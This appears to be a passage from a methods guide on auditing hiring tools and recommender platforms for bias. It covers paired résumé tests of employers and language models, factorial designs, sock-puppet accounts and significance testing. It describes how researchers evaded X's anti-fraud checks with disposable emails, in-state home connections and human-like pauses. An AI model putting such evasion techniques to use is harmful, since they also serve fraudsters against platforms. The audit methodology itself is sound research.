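Kline and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on American employers. They sent 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. The plan was to send each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection and registered their analysis plan in advance.

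Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for other features of the applications, the gap is 2.1 percentage points, and the impact ratio is about 0.92. Companies differed widely. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method that should keep false accusations to about one in twenty. There was almost no average gap between men and women, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Opposite gaps also offset each other in the pooled figures for the bank and the travel company.

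The study provides less evidence about screening software. Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little between the outside vendors that supply companies' hiring sites, and they infer that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between employers. This is reasonable evidence against a strong vendor effect, but it does not rule out an effect of configuration, since two employers on the same platform can set different filters and any resulting gap would appear as a difference between employers. The experiment also did not test personality tests or similar assessments, because the researchers filled in answers that would pass wherever an employer required one.

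Results for one job may not carry over to another at the same company. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications that they had sent to employers in 2016 and 2017. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for otherwise identical white men in management jobs, but only 1.7 points lower in office and administrative support. If a tool screens applicants for both kinds of job, an auditor should test it on both.

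### Language models in the recruiter's place

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the employer study to language models. They created four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows the results for five of the models.

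| Model | Share of applications passed | White rate minus Black rate | Only white version passed | Only Black version passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 points | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 points | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 points | 511 | 895 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 points | 871 | 904 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 points | 1,382 | 1,421 |

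GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by about as much as the employers in the field experiment did. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

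Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they tried to train bias out of the models, then came closer to neutral. That may be right, but their experiment didn't test this explanation, and the evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model.

The racial gaps are all small by the four-fifths rule. Even the 3-point gap for Llama-3.1-8B implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The largest sex gap was for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.8 points while passing only about a quarter of applications. Men's impact ratio was therefore roughly 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

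An auditor should look beyond the average gap between groups, as the results for GPT-oss-120b show. The model treated Black and white names almost equally overall, but more than two-fifths of the candidates it passed had a counterpart, identical except for the name, that it rejected. Gao and colleagues scored each profile only once, so their data cannot separate reactions to particular names from plain inconsistency. Either would make the outcome close to random for an applicant near the borderline.

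Other audits differ on the direction of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran, using newer models, found a difference of 0.2 points in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names, too small to distinguish from zero. Morla and colleagues found small effects in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest wherever an effect survived correction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier audit of over 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. A test that compared only Black with white applicants could have missed both effects because they would offset each other in the average.

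The measured bias may also depend on which output is tested. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it about phone interviews, but it gave men higher salary estimates in the study by Keita and colleagues. This is not a clean comparison, because the two studies used different profiles and the male and female versions in the salary study also differed in wording. The difference is still a good reason to test each output an employer uses, since an audit of interview decisions alone can't show whether a tool's starting pay suggestions are biased.

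### Varying many attributes at once

A paired test measures one attribute at a time. In a factorial test, the auditor randomises many attributes independently and estimates the weight of each from the same set of queries. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses this design to test how language models treat start-up founders. It crosses two genders, six origins, three names for each combination of gender and origin, two levels of education and three university countries. It submits each of the resulting 216 profiles 25 times.

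An audit of hotel recommendations shows how the method works with a longer list. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve language models to choose one hotel out of five, with 3,024 such choices per model. They randomised seven attributes of each hotel and its position in the list. Since the attributes varied independently, hotels with a high rating were no more likely than others to be cheap or to belong to a chain, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the rating by comparing how often models chose hotels with each rating:

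effect of a 4.7 rating = share of 4.7-rated hotels chosen − share of 3.9-rated hotels chosen

The same subtraction works for every attribute. Statisticians call the result an average marginal component effect because it averages over all combinations of the other attributes.

| Change | Effect on the chance of recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points |
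| Environmental certificate | +11.6 points |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points |
| Chain instead of independent | −1.8 points |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points |

A random choice among five hotels would pick each one 20% of the time, so the effects of rating and price are very large. Raising the price by $120 lowered a hotel's chance of being picked by 30 percentage points, or a quarter of a point per dollar, and other effects can be converted to dollars at that rate. Being first in the list, which has nothing to do with the hotel itself, was worth roughly 3 points, or about $12 a night. The effect of management replies was not significant, and Baig and colleagues also showed that it was smaller than 1.5 points, the threshold they had set beforehand for an effect to matter.

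They also asked the models to explain their choices. The explanations only partly matched the measured effects. The models rarely mentioned the hotel's position in the list, and they cited the brand more often than its influence justified. An auditor should not use a screening tool's stated reasons in place of the test.

An auditor could randomise licences, years of experience, employment gaps and commuting distance in warehouse applications in the same way. Average effects can mislead if the tool has filters. Suppose an employment gap lowers the chance of passing by 20 points for applicants with a driver's licence, and the tool rejects everyone without one. If half the test profiles have no licence, the average effect of a gap will be 10 points, even though the effect is 20 points for applicants with a licence and zero for the rest. The auditor can catch this by estimating the effect separately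 for each group, but estimating such interactions takes more data. In the hotel study, the smallest reliably detectable effect was about 2 points for most single attributes and more than 5 points for the combination of rating and number of reviews. Even with accurate weights, the auditor could not infer the organisation's objective, because different objectives can produce the same weights.

### Choosing queries efficiently

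An auditor with black-box access may face a limit on queries or have to pay for each one. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of queries by using earlier answers to choose each batch. They measure the difference in AUC between two groups, the same ranking measure that the Allegheny developers used.

The auditor records the tool's scores on a small, balanced sample of cases, then trains two simpler models that roughly reproduce them. One model makes the gap between the groups as large as the known scores allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two estimates. The auditor then submits to the tool the cases on which the two models' predictions differ most, adds the resulting scores to the data and retrains both models. The range narrows with each round until it is narrow enough to report.

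In a test on online comments, this method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while a random sample balanced by group needed 5,956. The researchers had deliberately built a large bias into the system they tested. The reduction was smaller on a commercial model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies, where the method needed 340 queries and the random sample needed 1,748. With an accepted error of 0.05, the figures for the biographies were 148 and 212, a difference that might not justify the extra work.

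The harder problem in hiring is that the method requires a known right answer for each case. Human readers can label a comment as abusive, but nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Checking whether a tool picks the better candidate requires a separate test.

In a paired test, a simpler way to reduce the number of pairs needed is to score each base profile once and build most of the pairs from profiles near the cut-off, where decisions are most likely to change. To estimate the overall effect, the auditor then has to weight the results by the share of real applicants who score in that range. If a fifth of real applicants score near the cut-off, and a Black-sounding name lowers their selection rate by 5 percentage points but has no effect on other applicants, the effect across all applicants is 1 percentage point.

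### What can go wrong

**Names that also signal class.** A name can suggest how educated or wealthy someone's parents were. *What's in a Name?* (2024) therefore describes its results as the effect of names on a language model, not of race. Kline and colleagues checked for this by comparing first names within each group of the same race and sex. They found no significant differences in contact rates, which suggests that employers were responding mainly to race. That result may not hold for software. When Morla and colleagues asked models what they inferred from names, the models' judgements of social status followed the intended race. An auditor can include names of different social standing within each race and see whether the racial gap persists. Even if class explains the gap, a tool that marks down names common among Black applicants still puts them at a disadvantage.

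**Unrealistic profiles.** Four applications that differ only in the candidate's name look like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted such sets for ranking, the models tied the candidates every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. This does not prove that the ties concealed a preference, because the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. But a set that always produces ties gives the auditor no information. When the sets also included candidates of varying quality, the models' answers to an open question described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests. Realistic detail also matters. Keita and colleagues cite research in which instructions to avoid bias worked on bare profiles but failed on profiles with realistic context, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points in favour of Black and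 female candidates. In a factorial test, the auditor should exclude impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with fifteen years' experience.

Paired applications can miss bias if their scores are far from the cut-off. If a name lowers an applicant's score by 5 points and the cut-off is 70, someone who would have scored 72 is rejected at 67, while someone who would have scored 95 or 40 gets the same result either way. A test that uses only excellent candidates could therefore find no changed decisions in a tool that penalises every Black applicant. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, compared two ways of finding the decisions that protected attributes had changed in a set of census records. The size of the change in score identified them well, with an AUC of 0.963. The share of the score that came from protected attributes did worse than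 chance, with an AUC of 0.265, because it ignored the cut-off. The 0.963 is somewhat inflated, since the same rescoring produced both the predictor and the right answers.

The position of the cut-off matters for the same reason. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found impact ratios close to 1 at its lowest hiring threshold and some evidence of disparities at higher ones, although those estimates were imprecise. An auditor who can see scores should report both the change in score and the number of decisions that change at the employer's actual cut-off.

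**Testing the model without the employer's settings.** Most of the language-model audits described here use a prompt that the researchers wrote. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, so the models could not compare a candidate with the job's requirements. Their results describe how 14 models respond to that prompt, and an employer's product built on one of those models may produce quite different results. In the pain study, the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration that an organisation uses.

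For the warehouse company, that means sending the pairs through the same form as real applications, with the company's prompt, filters and cut-off in place. Suppose the company filters out anyone who finished school before 2005. A test of the underlying model alone might show no effect of age, even though the filter removes nearly everyone over 40 before their applications reach the model. The auditor should file the results with the objective record for those settings, and rerun a sample of the pairs whenever the record changes.

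## Sock-puppet accounts

Paired applications work well when a tool scores each application on its own, but some hiring platforms also respond to what a user did earlier. A job board may show a warehouse worker more night shifts after she applies for one, and a candidate search may change its ranking for a recruiter who keeps opening the profiles of recent graduates. Because a single query has no such history, an auditor studying these platforms needs sock-puppet accounts, which are fake user accounts that the auditor runs.

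An auditor may also need accounts when a platform serves two sides of a market. Recruiters' clicks on a worker's profile can change which vacancies a job board shows her, and only a published profile attracts clicks. If a tool keeps no history and nobody on the other side of the market affects the result, paired applications are cheaper and easier to interpret.

### Setting up and running the accounts

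The auditor starts by creating profiles that differ only in the attribute under test. The profiles should resemble those of real users, so the auditor can take typical qualifications, salaries and wording from public job ads and CVs.

The accounts have to stay isolated from one another, because the platform may treat two accounts that share a browser or an internet address as one person. Differences in timing and location can also distort the comparison. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, ran all their accounts from one location and kept matched accounts within a few seconds of each other, because the pool of videos that YouTube can recommend changes constantly.

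Next, the auditor decides how the accounts will behave. A script such as "apply to the first ten jobs" is easy to repeat, but it may fail when the page layout changes, and it ignores what the jobs are. A language model can read each item and respond in character. *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues) describes a system in which the auditor demonstrates basic actions, such as searching and clicking, and model-driven accounts combine them to suit their assigned interests. The paper reports no audit results, so it is unclear whether these accounts would find anything that scripted ones miss.

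The log should record everything the platform showed each account, including items the account ignored, with the position and time of each item. It should also record failed registrations and blocked accounts. If the platform blocks more accounts in one group than in another, the remaining accounts may no longer be comparable, and the difference in blocking may itself be a finding.

The final step is to compare the accounts. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, advise auditors to specify the intervention, the outcome and the measure that turns the outcome into a number. On a job board, these might be a change in declared age, the ads shown to the account and the average pay in those ads.

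An account-based audit needs some identical accounts to measure how much results vary by chance, just as a paired test needs some repeated applications. Chandio and colleagues used at least eight synchronised runs in each experiment for this purpose. The analysis should also group all the ads shown to the same account or pair.

### Changing what the platform sees

Many sock-puppet audits confuse who a user is with what the user does. If an auditor has the "older" accounts read about pensions and the "younger" ones read about music festivals, a difference in their feeds could come from either the declared age or the reading. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define a quantity that separates the two:

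Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is the expected value. S is the attribute visible to the platform, with values s₀ and s₁, such as ages 25 and 55. The account's behaviour, π, is the rule it uses to decide what to do with each item. The quantity is the change in the expected outcome when the visible attribute changes and the behaviour stays the same.

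The accounts follow the same rule, but their actions can still differ. If X shows different posts to an account with a declared age of 55, that account will like different posts, and X may respond to those likes. The measured effect includes this feedback, which is appropriate if the auditor wants to know what a user would experience over several weeks. An auditor who wants only X's immediate response to age has to compare the accounts before they act.

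Morosini and colleagues applied this design to X after the US election of November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, each a prompt that gave a language model, GPT-4o, an age, a gender, a location and a political outlook. They planned 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in all, and divided each set of 80 into four groups of 20 that used the same prompt. X could infer an account's age from the declared birth date, its gender from the display name and its location from the internet address. In one group, these details matched the persona, and in each of the others, one detail was changed. For a persona of a man in Arizona aged between 30 and 49, the changes were a location in Texas, an age over 65 and a woman's name.

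The model read each post, then liked it, followed its author, read the replies or ignored it. Each account had eight sessions a day, half on the feed that X's algorithm selects and half on the chronological feed of accounts it followed. Of the 1,120 planned accounts, 826 went live, because the others failed verification. The live accounts recorded more than 200,000 posts in total.

The algorithmic feed had a 39% higher share of toxic posts and a 23% higher share of right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. The changes in age, gender and location had little effect on average. Two of 18 average effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

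The results for individual personas are harder to interpret. Of 252 effects, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to demographic details in different directions for different users, so the effects cancel out in the average. This is plausible, but each persona had only about 15 live accounts in each group. Standard errors from so few accounts are often too small, which would make chance differences look significant. The researchers call this part exploratory. An auditor with a similar budget would learn more about each persona by running fewer personas with more accounts each.

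The model also behaved unlike most people, opening the replies to 57% of posts. This matters less for the comparison between groups, because every account with the same persona followed the same prompt. It could matter more for the estimates of how the two feeds differ, since the accounts' behaviour influences what the algorithm selects.

### Separating the algorithm from the user

When a recruiter's shortlists contain few women, the ranking may have placed women low or the recruiter may have passed them over. The same problem arises on YouTube, where people who watch extreme videos may be following recommendations or their own taste. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two using automated accounts that started with the same viewing history and then diverged in what they watched (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual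 bots*).

They took the viewing histories of real people from a panel of 87,988 Americans. For each of 125 histories, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules. One always chose the top recommendation beside the video, another chose at random from that sidebar, and the last chose at random from the homepage. The researchers scored how partisan each video was and calculated:

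user's preference = control account's score − rule-following account's score

A positive result means that the person watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. On average, the result was positive for all three rules, and it was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The recommendations therefore had a moderating effect compared with what these people watched. In another experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

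The subtraction does not completely isolate preference, because YouTube had also been making recommendations to the real people, and these probably led to some of the videos in their histories. The subtraction therefore compares a person's mixture of choice and recommendation with recommendation alone. The accounts also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which could have affected how YouTube responded.

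An auditor could adapt the method to a candidate search that learns from recruiters. Two employer accounts would open the same 50 profiles. One would then repeat a real recruiter's later choices, and the other would always open the top-ranked candidate. If the second account opened fewer women's profiles, the ranking would be favouring men more than the recruiter's choices did. The auditor would need the recruiter's click history, which probably only the employer or the vendor has.

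### Four Chinese job boards

The most relevant account-based audit for hiring is *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* by Zhang and Kuhn (2025). They studied China's four largest job boards, which recommend vacancies to registered users. They examined whether the boards recommended different jobs to men and women with the same profile, and which information the boards used to do so.

One audit of four job boards used 2,240 fictitious job seekers, in 1,120 male-female pairs. The two profiles in a pair were identical except for the declared gender, which all four boards required, and a matching name. Both people worked in the same occupation, industry and city and were looking for another job of the same kind. The pairs covered 35 types of job on each board, in four cities, with a younger and an older version of each profile.

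The researchers logged in to both accounts in a pair at the same time, published their profiles and immediately collected up to 100 recommended jobs for each. Two weeks later, they logged in again, collected each account's top ten recommendations, applied to all ten, refreshed the page and collected the new top ten. They repeated this twice more at two-week intervals. Because the accounts always applied to whatever the board recommended, differences between the recommendations could not come from different tastes in jobs.

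Between July 2020 and April 2021, the accounts received 177,320 recommendations. Within pairs, 87.6% of the recommended ads were the same. The remaining 12.4% does not measure gender bias, because two identical profiles might also receive somewhat different lists, and the experiment included no identical pairs for comparison. Zhang and Kuhn therefore tested whether the ads shown only to the male profile differed systematically from those shown only to the female profile.

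| Feature of the ad | Gap among ads that only one of the pair saw | Gap across all recommended ads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertised pay | 1.5% higher for men | 0.2% |
| Experience required | 7.2% more for men | 0.9% |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more for women | 0.07 |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations more for men | 0.02 |

The gaps in the right-hand column are small because most ads went to both accounts. The wording differed more than the pay. Ads that only women saw were more likely to call for patience and carefulness, to mention facial features or figure, and to offer regular hours. Ads that only men saw were more likely to mention leadership, night work and working under pressure. The similar profiles probably helped to keep the gaps small. Both accounts in a pair had asked for the same narrow type of job, so the audit could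 not detect a board that steers women and men towards different occupations when they are less specific about the job they want.

The timing of the collections helped Zhang and Kuhn work out what the boards were using.

| When they collected the ads | Information newly available to the board |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately after publishing the profiles | The contents of the profile |
| Two weeks later, before any application | Recruiters' reactions to the profile |
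| Seconds after the first ten applications | The job seeker's own applications |

At the first collection, no recruiter had seen the profiles and the accounts had not viewed or applied for anything. The boards could use only the profiles, which differed only in gender and name, so the systematic gaps already present must have come from one of those two. Zhang and Kuhn consider the declared gender much more likely, because the boards did not have to guess it from a name. For the ads that only one of the pair saw, most of the gaps were about as large at the first collection as in the whole experiment. The pay gap was about three-quarters as large, and not statistically significant on its own.

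This supports their conclusion that matching on declared gender was the main cause, but the two accounts' lists also grew apart over time. The share of ads shown to only one account rose from 9.7% at the first collection to 17.6% at the last. As a result, the gap in stereotypically female wording across all ads widened from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10. Declared gender explains why the unshared ads differed in kind, while later events seem to have increased how many of them each account saw.

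The evidence about those later events is weaker. When recruiters had viewed a pair's profiles more often, the pair later received less similar lists, which suggests that the boards use recruiters' reactions. When Zhang and Kuhn looked only at the few seconds between an application and the next collection, the lists diverged further, but none of the gaps in job characteristics grew significantly.

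### From recommendations to screening

Zhang and Kuhn's accounts could each collect up to 80 recommendations for the main analysis. An applicant account in an audit of a screening tool collects much less, because it sends one application to a vacancy and receives a refusal, an invitation or nothing. A refusal looks the same whether the tool rejected the application or passed it on to a recruiter who rejected it. Applicant accounts therefore measure the combined result of the tool and the people who use it, as employer callbacks do in a correspondence study.

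A refusal that arrives within seconds of an application, or at three in the morning, probably came from software. A slower refusal during working hours may also be automated, because an employer can set the software to delay its refusals. Some platforms also tell users how often recruiters have viewed their profile. The pairs on the Chinese boards received about 16 views in their first two weeks, so view counts may show a difference sooner than invitations do. However, a view depends on both the profile's position in the search results and the recruiter's choice to open it.

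An auditor can see far more with an employer account on a recruitment platform. They can post a vacancy, apply to it from a set of applicant accounts, and read the score or rank of every application. Zhang and Kuhn mention an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2018) that examined résumé search engines from the employer's side. They also report that on one of their boards in 2018, 82% of the résumés recruiters downloaded came from applications and the rest from searches. An audit of the search function alone would have missed most of the hiring on that board.

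An employer account limits the audit because the auditor chooses the objective. For example, the auditor might open an account with the warehouse company's vendor, ask for five years' experience and a driver's licence, and find no difference in how the tool treats older and younger applicants. But the warehouse company asked for people who suit "a young, fast-moving team", and this did not test that instruction. The audit shows how the vendor's product behaves under the auditor's settings, which may not match any real customer's.

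A new account also lacks a real customer's history. If the vendor adapts the tool to each employer's past hires, an employer with ten years of records may get quite different rankings from an employer that registered last week. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem on X, which may weigh profile details differently for new accounts than for established ones.

The best remedy is to copy a real customer's settings from the objective record. Without those settings, the auditor can run the vendor's defaults and several plausible alternatives, and report the results for each. A gap that appears under every configuration probably comes from something the vendor supplies to all its customers. If a gap appears only with the instruction about a young team, the auditor should look for employers who use similar wording. Neither result shows what objective a particular employer set.

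### Results that depend on the design

Small decisions about the accounts can change what an audit finds. Chandio and colleagues trained accounts on 32 YouTube videos, either popular or obscure, and then had each account watch one more video before they collected recommendations. Changing that last video from obscure to popular raised the average view count of the recommended videos by 1.5 million for one training set and 2.9 million for the other. Replacing all 32 training videos had a smaller effect, of 0.8 million or 1.8 million views. An auditor who gives a recruiter account a long history should also control the last few profiles it opens, because these may matter more than the rest.

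Audits can also disagree about whether to use logged-in accounts. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between accounts logged in to YouTube and browsers that only kept YouTube's cookies, and they recommend the browsers, which need fewer resources. But they compared only four sets of recommendations of each kind, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used logged-in accounts throughout and report that logged-out browsing behaved differently in their tests, but they give no figures for those tests. An auditor would do better to run a small comparison on the platform being audited than to rely on either study.

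Errors in processing the data can make an effect appear where none exists. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked four AI systems to recommend restaurants, cafés and bars in two areas of Bali, and compared the answers with a list of 4,776 venues. He sent prompts describing different customers through the systems' paid interfaces, so he needed no fake accounts, but the same risk applies to audits that use them. One question was whether a listing on Foursquare, a directory of places, made a recommendation more likely.

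Venues listed on Foursquare at first seemed more likely to be recommended, with odds 1.70 times as high as those of other venues. But the software that matched names in the answers to the list of venues made mistakes, and these were related to whether a venue was on Foursquare. After Pitenin corrected the matching, the same recommendations gave an odds ratio of 0.84, which was not significantly different from 1.

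Another apparent effect came from how Pitenin had compiled the list. Venues with listed opening hours seemed less likely to be recommended, even after correction for multiple tests. He had added 70 venues by looking up names the AI systems had mentioned, and that lookup did not collect opening hours. Venues that were almost certain to have been recommended therefore appeared to have no hours. Pitenin's employer sells services that help venues become visible to AI systems. He had published his plan in advance and reports that the finding about Foursquare went against a commercially convenient hypothesis.

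The same mistake could easily occur in a hiring audit. Suppose an auditor submits applications under the names José Muñoz and John Miller, and the platform's ranking shows the first as "Jose Munoz". If the auditor's software matches names exactly, it will record José as missing, and the tool will seem to reject Hispanic applicants. Giving every test application a reference number avoids the problem if the platform displays the number. Otherwise, the auditor should check a sample of matches by hand for each group of names.

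### Legal and ethical limits

Platforms commonly forbid false profiles in their terms of service. The US case *Sandvig v. Barr* concerned only whether breaking a website's terms is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Morosini and colleagues, who worked with a law clinic, cite it more broadly as allowing researchers to break such terms, but a platform may still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. The law also differs in other countries, so an auditor needs legal advice before registering any accounts.

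Anti-fraud systems are often the more immediate obstacle. Platforms use puzzles, phone checks and automatic blocking to keep out fake users, and some of the Chinese boards blocked accounts that looked suspicious. To avoid detection on X, Morosini and colleagues gave their accounts disposable email addresses and home internet connections in the right state, and made them pause as a human reader would. Fraudsters use the same methods, so platforms have good reason to block accounts that use them.

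These systems can also distort the results. About 78% of the planned accounts that showed X their persona's own details went live, compared with 68% of those that showed a changed location, though this difference could be due to chance. Morosini and colleagues argue that failed registrations could not have biased their results, because all the accounts for a persona followed the same prompt. In a hiring audit, a registration system that turned away more applicants from one group would be part of the screening, and the auditor should report it.

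The main ethical concern is harm to people who do not know that the accounts are fake. Zhang and Kuhn describe the inconvenience to recruiters as negligible because machines make the recommendations. That is fair for the first collection, which required no applications, but each profile later applied to 30 jobs, for a total of about 67,000 applications to real employers. A fictitious candidate can also take a real one's place on a shortlist. The first collection revealed enough that an auditor with a similar question could stop there and remove the profiles before many recruiters see them.

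Fake vacancies can do more harm than fake applicants, because real people may spend time applying for a nonexistent job and hand over their personal data. Fake employer accounts are safer on a closed copy of the platform, where the auditor supplies every applicant. Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could run artificial users in such a copy before they release a change, and that regulators could use standard sets of accounts to check compliance. Both proposals would require the platform's cooperation.

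In health care and public services, fake accounts are rarely acceptable. A false benefit claim may be a criminal offence whatever its purpose, and a false report of child neglect could send an investigator to a family's home. Auditors should submit invented cases only to a test system that the agency or hospital keeps separate from its real work.

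## Analysing records of who was selected

Auditors can rarely send invented cases to a hospital or a benefits agency, but they can study the decisions it has already made. Selection records show how a tool treated real applicants under the settings the organisation used. But those applicants differ in many ways at once, so an auditor can find a gap between groups without learning what caused it.

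### Choosing the stage and the unit

A selection rate depends on where the stage begins and ends. Suppose the 400 applicants for the warehouse job were 200 men and 200 women, and the driver's licence filter rejected 20 men and 80 women. The tool then scored the rest and passed 24 of 180 men and 16 of 120 women, which is 13.3% of each. An auditor who received only the scored applications would calculate an impact ratio of 1.0. Of all applicants, however, the tool passed 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. The employer may have a good reason to require a licence, but the filter is part of the tool and belongs in the audit.

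If the stage being audited ends too late, such as at hiring, the result mixes the tool's selections with the recruiters' choices, and one can offset the other. At Barcelona Activa, the ratio for hires looked much better than the ratio for full-time shortlists.

The auditor also has to choose between counting applications, which suits questions about how the tool decides, and counting people, which suits questions about how many were affected. Someone who applied to the same job three times should usually count once, because the standard significance tests assume that cases are independent. Each calculation should cover one job and one objective record, so that it doesn't average over different cut-offs or instructions.

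### Testing whether a gap could be chance

The usual test for a difference between two selection rates is the pooled two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying chance of selection, and estimates that chance from all the applicants together. With selection rates s₁ and s₂ and group sizes n₁ and n₂:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

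The denominator of the second formula is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, so a z of 4 means the observed gap is four times that size. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose an employer uses a tool for two jobs, and 500 white and 500 Black applicants apply for each.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z |
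| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 | 200 of 500 (40%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 0.70 | 4.0 |
| Job 2 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 320 of 500 (64%) | 0.94 | −1.3 |
| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 0.92 | 1.8 |

For job 1, p is 0.34. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 3 percentage points, but the actual gap is 12, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio is also below four-fifths. For job 2, Black applicants do slightly better, by an amount that chance could easily explain. The pooled figures pass both tests even though job 1 has a serious disparity.

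Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose job 1 selects 30% of applicants from every group and job 2 selects 60%. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for job 1 and the rest for job 2, while 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for job 2 and the rest for job 1, the pooled rates are 36% and 54%, a ratio of 0.67. The gap comes entirely from which jobs each group applied for. A stratified test such as Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel avoids this error by comparing the groups within each job before combining the results. It is useful when each job has too few applicants to test alone. But opposite gaps in different jobs can still cancel out in the combined result, so the auditor should also look at each job separately.

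As with McNemar's test, sample size affects z but not the impact ratio. With 50,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 40% and 39% would give a z of 3.2 and a ratio of 0.975, a real but small difference. When a group has very few applicants, the formula for z is unreliable, and Fisher's exact test is the usual replacement.

### Correcting for many jobs

Testing many jobs separately will produce some false alarms, just as many comparisons between names do. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The auditor converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for each p-value is its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by 0.05. Here is the calculation for five jobs.

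| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The auditor finds the last row where the p-value is at or below its threshold, here the third, and flags that job and every job above it. Without a correction, the fourth job would be flagged too. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.01 for every test, would flag only the first.

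The correction suits a survey of many jobs. An applicant rejected for job 4, or a regulator who had already decided to investigate it, could reasonably consider that job's p-value alone.

### When group membership is unknown

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. An auditor who drops these people from the calculation assumes that they resemble the people who answered. A safer approach is to report how far the ratio could move if they don't. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a review of published bias audits, use a simple pair of bounds. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x further applicants have no recorded group, then:

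lowest possible rate = s ÷ (a + x)

highest possible rate = (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose the tool selects 200 of 500 white applicants and 180 of 500 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not state their race. If all 200 were Black, the Black selection rate could range from 180 ÷ 700, about 26%, if none of them were selected, to 380 ÷ 700, about 54%, if all were. With the white rate held at 40%, the ratio could range from 0.64 to 1.36.

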